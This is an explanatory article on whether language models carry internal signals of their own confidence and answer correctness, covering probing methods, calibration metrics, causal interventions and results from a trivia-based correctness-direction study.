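# Do language models track their own confidence and factual correctness before they answer?

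## What does it mean for a model to be confident before it answers?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It usually answers factual questions fluently, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or if the model's source doesn't support it. Readers can't identify hallucinations by their fluency, so much research looks for other signs that an answer is wrong or will be wrong. Some of these signs are in numbers the network computes while it processes the question, before it produces any of the answer.

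In this research, confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, and it need not involve anything like a feeling of sureness. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of the field by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), distinguishes confidence from uncertainty, which it defines as how widely a model's possible outputs or internal states spread. Researchers can test a confidence estimate by checking whether the answer is correct, but they have no correct value to compare a spread with.

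### From a question to the first word of an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It might receive the town name "Hungerford" as "Hunger" and "ford". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The largest Polish model in Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) has 50 layers, and each of its activations holds 4,096 numbers.

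Each layer adds to the list it receives and does not replace it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from attention, which copies information between tokens, and $m$ comes from a small network that works on each token separately. The running total $x$ is the residual stream. Attention in these models is causal: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

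Because of that restriction, the activation at the end of a question cannot depend on the answer, and the activation at the end of an answer cannot depend on a later request to rate that answer. The restriction also means that if a researcher pastes a model's own answer back into the prompt, the activations are the same as when the model first wrote it, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out, so finished answers are easy to study.

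At the last layer the model converts the activation at the current position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Five positions along one question

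In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked several models, "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" Suppose the prompt then ends with "Answer:" and the model writes "United Kingdom" and a line break. Experiments on confidence take readings at five places in this text.

| Position | In the example | What the activation can depend on |
|---|---|---|
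| Last token of the subject's name | "ford" | the question as far as the town's name |
| Last token of the question | the question mark | the whole question |
| Last token before the answer | the colon after "Answer" | the whole prompt |
| Answer tokens | "United", "Kingdom" | the prompt and the answer so far |
| First token after the answer | the line break | the prompt and the whole answer |

The subject's last token matters because "Hunger" alone could be the start of a film title. The model can only gather facts about the town of Hungerford once it has processed "ford". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the same explanation for "Space Needle", since "Space" could just as well be the start of "Space Jam".

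Geva and colleagues traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts, using queries that the models completed correctly. In the early layers, the small per-token networks add information about the subject to the activation at its last token. When the researchers translated that activation into its 50 most likely vocabulary tokens, close to half were words associated with the subject. The query's final position receives information about what the query asks for, such as an owner or a country, and then, in higher layers, retrieves the matching fact from the subject's position. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

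By the last token of the question, the model has enough information to work out what is being asked. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the model's activations at this token. In some prompts it is also the last token before the answer, though chat models usually have formatting tokens in between.

The model computes the probabilities of the first answer token from the final-layer activation at the last token before the answer. The network may therefore have nearly settled on a first token, such as "United", before it has produced any of the answer. A signal in the late layers at this position could come from an assessment of the question, or only from how much more probable one first token is than the alternatives. A pre-answer signal is information about correctness that is present at or before this position, once the model has processed the question.

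A post-answer signal is information that becomes readable once the answer exists. Most of the tokens in a long reply are padding. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) singles out the "exact answer tokens", the ones that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. The first token after the answer is also useful, because it can draw on the whole answer without being part of it. This makes it easier to separate an evaluation of the answer from the answer's content.

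### Confidence from the output

Three measures of confidence need no access to activations, and they are the natural competitors of any internal signal.

The token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token it produced. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. If "United" had probability 0.8 and "Kingdom" 0.9, the answer had probability 0.72. Researchers often average the log-probabilities over tokens, since a plain sum penalises long answers. The measure's weakness is that it depends on wording. Liang and colleagues give the example of a model that divides its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10" and so looks unsure, even though both are the same answer.

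Verbal confidence is the confidence level a model gives when asked how sure it is. In *ConfTuner* (2025), the model writes its answer and then a line such as "Confidence: 80%". The model selects the 80 as a token from a probability distribution, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the number reflects any internal estimate. Verbal confidence is popular mostly because it works on commercial models that don't expose their probabilities.

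Output consistency is how strongly a model's answers agree across many samples on the same question. If the model answers "the United Kingdom" in nine of ten samples, consistency is high. Deciding whether answers agree requires judging their meaning, so semantic entropy, a widely used measure, measures the spread over meanings instead of strings. Sampling requires several runs per question. It also misses confident errors, in which the model gives the same wrong answer each time with high probability.

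### Ranking answers and getting the numbers right

Confidence scores can be judged separately on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Calibration means that the scores match the actual share of correct answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are right.

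AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

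If we halve every score, the order doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 5/6. The same is true of any rescaling that preserves order. But the average score drops from 0.66 to 0.33 while 60% of the answers are still right, so the halved scores are badly calibrated.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the damage. It sorts the $n$ answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

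$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With two bins split at 0.5, the original scores put four answers in the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. The lower bin holds one wrong answer at 0.3, so the ECE is 1/5 × 0.3, or 0.06. Halving the scores puts all five answers in the lower bin and raises the ECE to 0.27. Five answers are far too few for a real estimate, and the result depends on where the bins fall. A low ECE also doesn't prove that a score is useful. Liang and colleagues note that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. In the example, giving every answer a score of 0.6 would achieve this without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

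Temperature scaling, the usual correction for miscalibrated probabilities, divides all logits by a single positive number τ before the softmax. With logits of 2 and 0, the leading option has probability 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.73 at τ = 2. The most probable option is the same at every τ, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues fitted τ on held-out data and cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method can only correct systematic errors in confidence. It preserves the ranking of questions by confidence when there are two options and can change it somewhat when there are more, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

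Orgad and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations, on Mistral-7b-instruct answering trivia questions. The probes' AUROC was 0.76 at the last token of the question, 0.85 at the exact answer tokens, and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the verbal confidence of Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

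### Four things that go by the name of knowing

Writers on language models use "know" loosely. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) describes a common test in which a model counts as knowing a fact if it completes one sentence correctly, even though it may complete a paraphrase differently. Four senses of the word are worth distinguishing when discussing a model's confidence.

The most basic form of confidence is recognising the subject of the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in activation space, read at the last token of a name, that separate names about which a model can recall some facts from names about which it recalls none. A model can recognise names nearly perfectly and still get the facts wrong. Brzezinka compared famous Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians with invented ones, using 42 famous and 42 invented names in each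 category. Simple statistics of the activations told famous from invented with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. That model answered correctly in all five samples for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the 11-billion-parameter model did so for 19. The judge was harsh and sometimes failed answers for being cut short, but a more lenient one gave 6 and 33, so the gap remained. This is a small preprint, but it doesn't take a large sample to show that a model can recognise a name without getting the facts right.

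A model's expectation of being right is specific to that model and the question. A model may have learned a lot about Hungerford and still be unable to give its population. The same question can be easy for one model and too hard for another, so the label a probe has to predict comes from running the model and marking its answer.

Representing a statement as true is also different, because the statement need not be the model's own. A model could process "Hungerford is in France" and represent the sentence as false. It could also represent the right answer internally but give the wrong one. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes for the correct option were more accurate than the models' own answers, and that probes for the option the model was about to choose were often more than 90% accurate. The probes for the correct option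 may have done better partly because they were trained on labeled answers.

Finally, confidence can mean giving the same answer every time. A model can repeat a mistake it picked up in training as consistently as it repeats a fact. Orgad and colleagues distinguish errors that a model repeats in every sample from errors that turn up occasionally among many others.

"Factual consistency" is also ambiguous. It can mean agreement with the facts, with a text that the user supplied, or between samples. If a supplied article wrongly places Hungerford in Ireland, ten samples that all read "Ireland" are consistent with the article and with one another, but false. Liang and colleagues call agreement with the facts "correctness" and include support from a supplied text in what they call "grounding". A detector built to measure correctness can fail to measure grounding, and vice versa.

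### Decodable, transferable, used

Claims that a model has an internal sense of its own correctness also differ in strength. The weakest is that correctness can be decoded from the model's internal state, meaning that a probe trained on some questions predicts correctness on other questions of the same kind. The probe can do this using anything that correlates with correctness in those questions. If the model is good at geography and bad at sport, a probe that has only learned to tell the two topics apart will score well.

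A stronger claim is that the signal carries over to new kinds of questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on general trivia. The probes still worked on questions about cities and birth years but failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Transfer rules out shortcuts found only in the training set, but not ones that both sets share. For example, a probe could be detecting how famous the subject is, since questions about famous subjects are easier in both trivia and geography.

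The strongest claim is that the model uses the information. Even a perfectly accurate probe cannot establish this, because it may read something that the rest of the network ignores, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains. *Representation in large language models* (2025) says that an activation represents something only if the system uses the information and the activation plays a role in the resulting behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the activation and observing the output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), such interventions were far more selective than probes and identified only a few locations where the information affected the output.

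Evidence that a model uses an internal signal also applies only to a particular behaviour and token position. Ferrando and colleagues steered a model (they added a chosen vector to its activations as it ran) from the subject's last token onwards, and this changed whether it declined to answer. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B along directions for high and low confidence. This changed the confidence the model then stated when they steered at the first token after the answer, but not when they steered at the last token before it.

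## How is a signal read from activations, and how is its use tested?

To train a correctness probe, researchers need examples of both correct and incorrect answers from the model. A model that is nearly always right produces too few errors to learn from, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose question sets on which their models scored in the middle range. They also avoided multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess adds a misleading label to the training data.

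### Making a correctness probe

The researchers ran each model on a question and saved its activations from many layers at the question's last token. They then let the model answer at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token, so each question had one answer and one label. At higher temperatures, a model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, and an activation saved before the answer can't predict which will happen.

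They graded each answer 1 or 0 against a reference answer and counted "I don't know" as wrong. Grading introduces its own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade answers to trivia questions and compared its grades with those from exact string matching. The two methods agreed on 93.2% of the short first answers and 83.8% of the wordier second attempts. Because some labels are wrong or debatable, even an ideal probe would have an AUROC below 1.0.

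The language model stays fixed throughout. The researchers train only the classifier, and the simplest classifier needs just two averages: the mean activation over questions the model answered correctly, and the mean over questions it got wrong. The correctness direction $w$ is the difference between them, and the score of a new activation $h$ is its distance from the midpoint $\mu$ along that direction:

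$$w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_{\text{correct}} + \mu_{\text{wrong}}\right), \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{|w|}$$

Suppose activations held two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ = (2, 2), the midpoint is (2, 0), and the length of $w$ is √8, or about 2.83. A new question with the activation (3, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1, 2). The dot product with $w$ is 1×2 + 2×2 = 6, and dividing by 2.83 gives a score of +2.12, on the "correct" side. A question with the activation (1, 0) differs from the midpoint by (−1, 0) and scores −2/2.83, or −0.71. These scores can rank questions, which is enough to compute AUROC, but turning them into probabilities such as "70% likely to be right" requires fitting a further conversion.

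Researchers must also choose which layer the probe reads. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions for this choice alone, and tried every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. To test whether the signal can be decoded, they split the remaining trivia questions into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating so that each part was used once for testing. To test whether the signal transfers out of distribution, they applied the direction learned from trivia to questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals, simple sums and school mathematics.

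### More flexible classifiers

Logistic regression also uses one direction, but finds it by fitting the labels. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which probes for the correct option in multiple-choice questions, writes the prediction as

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot r + b)$$

where $r$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 (it turns 2.12 into 0.89 and −0.71 into 0.33).

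The two methods can give different directions. Suppose the first number in the example also varies by 10 from topic to topic, while the second changes almost only with correctness. The difference of means still weights both numbers equally, but logistic regression would put most of the weight on the second because topic affects it less.

When an activation holds more numbers than there are training questions, a linear probe can almost always separate those questions perfectly, even if their labels are random. For example, an activation in Gemma 3 27B holds 5,376 numbers, and Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 questions in their experiments on verbal confidence. A perfect score on the training questions is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a signal. Researchers add a penalty on large weights and score the probe only on questions left out of training.

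Nonlinear probes, such as small neural networks or collections of decision trees, can find patterns that no single direction captures, for example when correct answers lie at both ends of a line and wrong ones in the middle. But a powerful enough probe may be computing the property itself, from information that the model never combined in that way. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a linear probe partly because a model can more plausibly use linearly encoded information while it answers. They accept that this may underestimate how much the activations could predict, and a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

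Some researchers first convert the activation into more interpretable parts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx c + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, the $d_j$ are the dictionary's directions, and nearly all of the strengths $f_j$ are zero for any one activation. The dictionary's entries are called features, and researchers describe a feature from the texts on which it is active. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on mentions of living rooms. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find their directions for known and unknown names.

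Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no consistent gain from building probes on sparse autoencoder features. For each of 113 yes/no classification tasks, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They fitted logistic regression to those features and compared the result with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations. They then used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with the feature-based probes among the candidates and once without. They chose a feature-based probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. When the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, feature-based probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. Tasks such as spotting front-page headlines are quite different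 from predicting a model's own errors, but the result gives no reason to assume that a sparse autoencoder will improve a correctness probe.

### Ruling out other explanations

A probe's good score shows that its signal correlates with correct answers, but the signal may only reflect the question's difficulty, which anyone could estimate without looking inside the model. So researchers train a comparison classifier on the question's text alone, with the same labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a separate model to convert each question into 3,072 numbers and trained their comparison classifiers on those.

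The strength of this control depends on the baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a baseline using question features predicted correctness across questions about as well as the hidden states did, although the hidden states still carried a signal that helped distinguish between two answers to the same question. It also notes that a fine-tuned language model is a stronger text-based baseline. A probe that outperforms a baseline using word counts may still do worse than such a model.

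Tests should also check whether a probe is only picking up simple properties of the text. In the error-detection experiments, Kumaran and colleagues built a classifier from the lengths of the question and answer and 100 word-frequency features of each. It predicted whether the model would endorse its own answer with an AUROC of only 0.564, so their probes weren't simply responding to long answers or particular words.

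Measures taken from the model's own output are a harder baseline for a probe to beat. If a probe only recovers the token log-probabilities, there is little point in reading activations, because the log-probabilities are easier to get directly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a correctness probe with three output measures on medical questions. The first is the average spread of the next-token probabilities over the first 20 tokens. The second is the share of three random samples that agree with the temperature-zero answer. The third, P(True), is calculated by asking the model whether an answer is correct and dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, P(True) is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

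The fairest comparison is to fit a classifier to the output measures and the text, then add the activations and measure the gain. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) did this for a probe that predicts when a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding activations raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the uncertainty interval for the gain (−0.001 to 0.137) just included zero. The same probe beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.11. That result alone would have made the evidence for reading activations look much stronger. The paper recommends measuring the gain from adding activations as the default test.

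Training a second probe on random labels tests whether the first probe's flexibility explains its score. Hewitt and Liang did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) and called the gap between the two scores selectivity. A probe that scores 0.80 on real labels and 0.75 on random ones has a selectivity of 0.05. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that nobody can tell from such a small gap whether the probe found the property or exploited something irrelevant. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tests, linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

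A probe can do well on random labels, even in sentences it hasn't seen, if the same words recur with the same labels. Hewitt and Liang gave each word one random label wherever it occurred, so a probe could memorise the label of "love" and get it right in a new sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which has little to do with language. In correctness data, each question usually occurs only once, so memorised labels don't help with held-out questions. Shuffling all the labels should therefore give a held-out AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a clearly higher figure points to a leak between training and test data.

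Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from hidden states at different positions in a chain of thought. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by detecting the position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control by 0.284 AUROC on average in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same method would work for topics. If the labels were shuffled within geography and within sport, a probe that detects only the topic would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

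Overlap between training and test questions causes a related problem. If one question about Einstein is in the training set and another is in the test set, a probe can learn that the model tends to answer questions about Einstein correctly. Putting all questions about a subject on the same side of the split prevents this. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) applies this rule to text passages in its main experiment on pretraining and uses separate pools of training and test sentences in another experiment.

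Finally, picking the best-scoring layer can inflate the reported score. Suppose researchers test an uninformative probe on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. Its AUROC will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.06 through chance. If they tried 30 layers with independent scores and reported the best, that score would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but the bias is always upward. *LUMOS* (2026) avoids it by choosing the layer on a development set and reporting results on a separate test set.

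None of these controls checks whether the researchers contrasted the right things. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built difference-of-means directions meant to represent whether a model is being tested, using 36 combinations of wording around identical task text. Two directions from the same wording but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

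This problem is less likely to affect a correctness probe than a direction built by contrasting different kinds of text, because the questions answered rightly and wrongly share one prompt format. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that a direction built the standard way captured "answer-ness", and that separating right answers from wrong ones required a contrast aimed at correct answers.

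### Why a decodable signal may be unused

A probe could pass all of these controls and still reveal nothing about how the model behaves. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the network stores the property of interest, $y$, twice, so that $h = (y, y)$. A probe may rely on the first copy while the later layers use only the second. The probe then predicts $y$ perfectly, but the copy it reads has no effect on the output.

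In the error-detection experiments, probes could predict the model's verdict on its own answer from activations at several token positions after the answer. But when Kumaran and colleagues intervened at those positions, they found that some had no influence on the verdict.

### Steering

Activation steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activation $r$ while the model runs, with a strength $\alpha$:

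$$\tilde{r} = r + \alpha v$$

In the two-number example, adding $w$ = (2, 2) to the low-scoring activation (1, 0) gives (3, 2) and raises the score from −0.71 to +2.12. The arithmetic guarantees this increase, so the experiment tests whether the model's output also changes.

To make their steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations for the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and subtracted the average for the 25 with the lowest, using only questions the model had answered correctly. They scaled the vector to 3% of the activation's usual length, multiplied it by 2 or 5, added it at one position and layer, and let the model state its confidence. If stated confidence rises when the vector is added and falls when it is subtracted, the later layers respond to that direction. This doesn't prove that the model relies on the direction without steering, and higher stated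 confidence doesn't make an answer more accurate.

A large enough push can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to confidence. Kumaran and colleagues checked how far their steered activations strayed from normal ones and concluded that they stayed within the normal range. But at the stronger setting, cosine similarity to the original activation fell to between 0.992 and 0.995, slightly below the level of about 0.997 or higher found in 95% of natural pairs of activations. Their better argument against disruption is that an equally large push at the next token had no such effect on confidence.

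Random directions are a common but weak control. In *Confidence Without Cause*, an intervention had about 90 times the effect of a random direction, but only three to five times the effect of intervening at random sites or inserting activations from other problems.

### Patching in saved activations

Activation patching takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the text normally and the researchers save its activations. In the second, they corrupt part of the input, for example by replacing the answer's tokens with average values, and the behaviour breaks down. In the third, they corrupt the input again but put back one saved activation, at one position and one layer. They then measure how much of the behaviour returns:

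$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Recovery is the share of the lost confidence that patching restores. If stated confidence drops from 0.85 to 0.05 after the corruption and patching raises it to 0.25, recovery is 0.20/0.80, or 25%. Kumaran and colleagues measured 24.3% recovery when they restored the activations at the first token after the answer at layer 25, and −1.4% when they restored those at the next token.

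Recovery shows that the restored activation contains enough information to bring back at least part of the behaviour. It doesn't identify which part of the activation caused the recovery, since the patch restores thousands of numbers, some of which may describe the answer's content. Patching only a few directions narrows this down, but it can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant, as happened in work by Makelov and colleagues that Jiang cites.

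### Replacing activations with their mean

Mean ablation replaces an activation with an average over many questions, which removes whatever was specific to the current question. In the two-number example, the average over equal numbers of right and wrong answers is the midpoint (2, 0), which scores zero. This midpoint need not represent medium confidence. Kumaran and colleagues make the comparison that averaging the representations of "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't produce "mediocre".

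If ablating an activation makes the behaviour collapse, the model needed the information at that position and layer. If the behaviour doesn't change, the same information may be available elsewhere. In Kumaran and colleagues' error-detection experiments, patching the first token after the answer restored 74% of the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, yet ablating that token alone made almost no difference. They then ablated it together with the answer's last token. At layer 27, the model's sensitivity (where zero means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) was 0.31 with both tokens ablated, compared with 0.82 when only the answer's last token was ablated. The two positions apparently hold overlapping copies of the information, which ablating one position at a time can't reveal.

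A narrower method deletes one direction and leaves the rest of the activation in place. Deleting the difference-of-means direction makes the two group averages equal. For example, averages of (3, 1) and (1, −1) both become (1, −1). Deleting a direction found by logistic regression doesn't guarantee this. Jiang deleted probe directions from small models trained on tasks such as tracking brackets, then trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were as accurate as the old ones, so the deletion hadn't removed the information, and the size of any drop in performance couldn't show whether the model needed it.

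Jiang then repeated the deletion until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms in two pretrained models, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The models were small and the tasks were formal, but an ablation study of confidence could easily train a second probe after a deletion.

### Swapping activations between questions

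Swapping takes an activation from the model's run on one question (the donor) and inserts it into the run on another (the recipient). If a low-confidence donor lowers the stated confidence on a high-confidence recipient while the recipient's question and answer stay the same, the activation carries information related to confidence.

Inserting any activation from elsewhere may disrupt the model, so Kumaran and colleagues paired both high- and low-confidence recipients with both high- and low-confidence donors. They used the same recipients with both kinds of donor, and matched donors to recipients by question and answer length. Swaps between a donor and recipient with the same confidence level measure the general disruption. The effect of interest is any further shift towards the donor's confidence when the levels differ.

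This design makes it unlikely that the activation carries only the content of one particular answer. But it can't separate confidence from other properties that vary with it, because low-confidence donors probably also come from harder questions about less familiar subjects. A swap could lower the stated confidence even if it transferred only the model's response to that difficulty or unfamiliarity.

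## Can activations predict, before the first word, whether the answer will be right?

In an early attempt at this prediction, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they knew the answer. Their paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, calls this estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know".

They tried two versions. In one, the model had to reply to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They had hoped this version would adapt well to new kinds of questions after a few examples, but it didn't bring large benefits. The other version added a value head, a small extra output that converts an activation into a single number, independent of the next-token scores. They read P(IK) from this head at the last token of the question.

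P(IK) is an estimate of a success rate. If a model samples ten answers to a question and seven are right, the head receives seven labels of 1 and three of 0. With the usual training penalty, its average loss on that question is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p$ = 0.7. The probes in the later studies mostly learn from one label per question, so they can't distinguish a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time from one it always gets right.

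Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe P(IK) as performing satisfactorily but struggling with new tasks, and point out that the models were proprietary and no code was released. The models were also finetuned for the purpose. Finetuning can add information to a network, so a good P(IK) score doesn't show that the original model already had an estimate of its own success.

Two studies from 2024 are closer to the later probes. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva estimated whether a model knows facts about an entity, such as a historical figure. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced with a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues found a linear difference in hidden states between queries the model had seen in training and those it hadn't. Neither knowing about an entity nor having seen a query in training is quite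 the same as answering correctly.

### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues left their models unchanged and used a simple probe, the difference between two averages. They tested six open models, with sizes given in billions of parameters (B): Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B, and a 32B Qwen model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They gave each model three worked examples before the question to keep its answers in the expected format.

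They learned the correctness direction from about 48,500 questions in TriviaQA, a large general trivia dataset, and tested it on held-out trivia and five other datasets. Three were factual: 10,000 questions about which country a city is in, 16,000 about notable people's birth years, and 9,000 about which country won an Olympic event. The other two were 6,000 simple sums, such as 5 plus 2, and GSM8K's 8,000 school math problems.

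The researchers compared the direction with two baselines: verbal confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and the text-only classifier described earlier, trained on the same trivia labels. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models, with logistic regression as the text-only classifier.

| Test questions | Trivia direction | Text-only classifier | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
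| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the direction outperforms both baselines. The exception was Llama 70B, where the classifier scored 0.76 and the direction scored 0.83. A stronger text-only classifier, built from decision trees, scored between 0.83 and 0.90 and beat the direction for all six. An AUROC of about 0.8 on trivia is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model assesses its own knowledge, because a classifier without access to the model's activations can score higher by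 learning which kinds of questions the model gets wrong.

This comparison somewhat favors the text-only classifiers, which used more flexible methods than the difference of means applied to the activations. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on both text and activations, so we don't know whether adding activations would improve on predictions from the text alone.

The direction compares better with the baselines on new kinds of questions. On cities, it beat the better of the two baselines by 7 to 22 points (hundredths of AUROC) for every model, and on birth years by 6 to 12. These margins come from the paper's results table, but its text gives different ones. On Olympic medals, the direction's advantage was 11 points for Llama 70B and less than 1 for Mistral 7B, while Qwen 2.5 7B's text-only classifier beat its direction by almost 4. On sums, the direction did well for all six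 models, but Llama 70B's verbal confidence did better (0.91 against 0.84).

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the text-only classifiers rely on patterns in the wording of trivia questions that don't hold elsewhere. The results on sums fit this explanation. For the DeepSeek model, the text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.34, so it tended to rank the sums the model got wrong above those it got right. The direction must have picked up something less tied to trivia, but that may not be an estimate of correctness. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and the actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest. We would also expect this pattern if the direction measured fame, so that possibility needs separate tests.

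### Limits of the trivia direction

A direction can rank questions on a new topic well but still give poor yes-or-no predictions. The researchers also turned the scores into such predictions, using a cut-off chosen on the training data. When they applied the trivia direction and its cut-off to Ministral 8B's answers about cities, the AUROC was 0.84 but accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. A direction and cut-off learned from city questions had an accuracy of 0.77. Using such a probe on a new kind of question therefore requires some labelled examples of that kind, if only to reset the cut-off.

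Directions learned from the other sets each worked reasonably well on their own kind of question, but many didn't transfer to other kinds. Most were nearly at right angles to one another, although the directions for cities and birth years were more similar to each other and to the trivia direction. The researchers conclude that some of the directions capture cues particular to one set of questions instead of correctness. The trivia direction probably transferred best because trivia topics are so varied that no single cue works for all of them.

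The trivia direction was nearly useless on GSM8K, and the choice of layer explains only part of this. Even when the researchers picked the best layer for GSM8K itself, which biases the result upward, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68. Probes trained on GSM8K had accuracies of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the trivia direction, so the activations contain some information about success in mathematics, mostly along other directions. One likely reason is that the model still has to work through the problem after the probe reads its activations.

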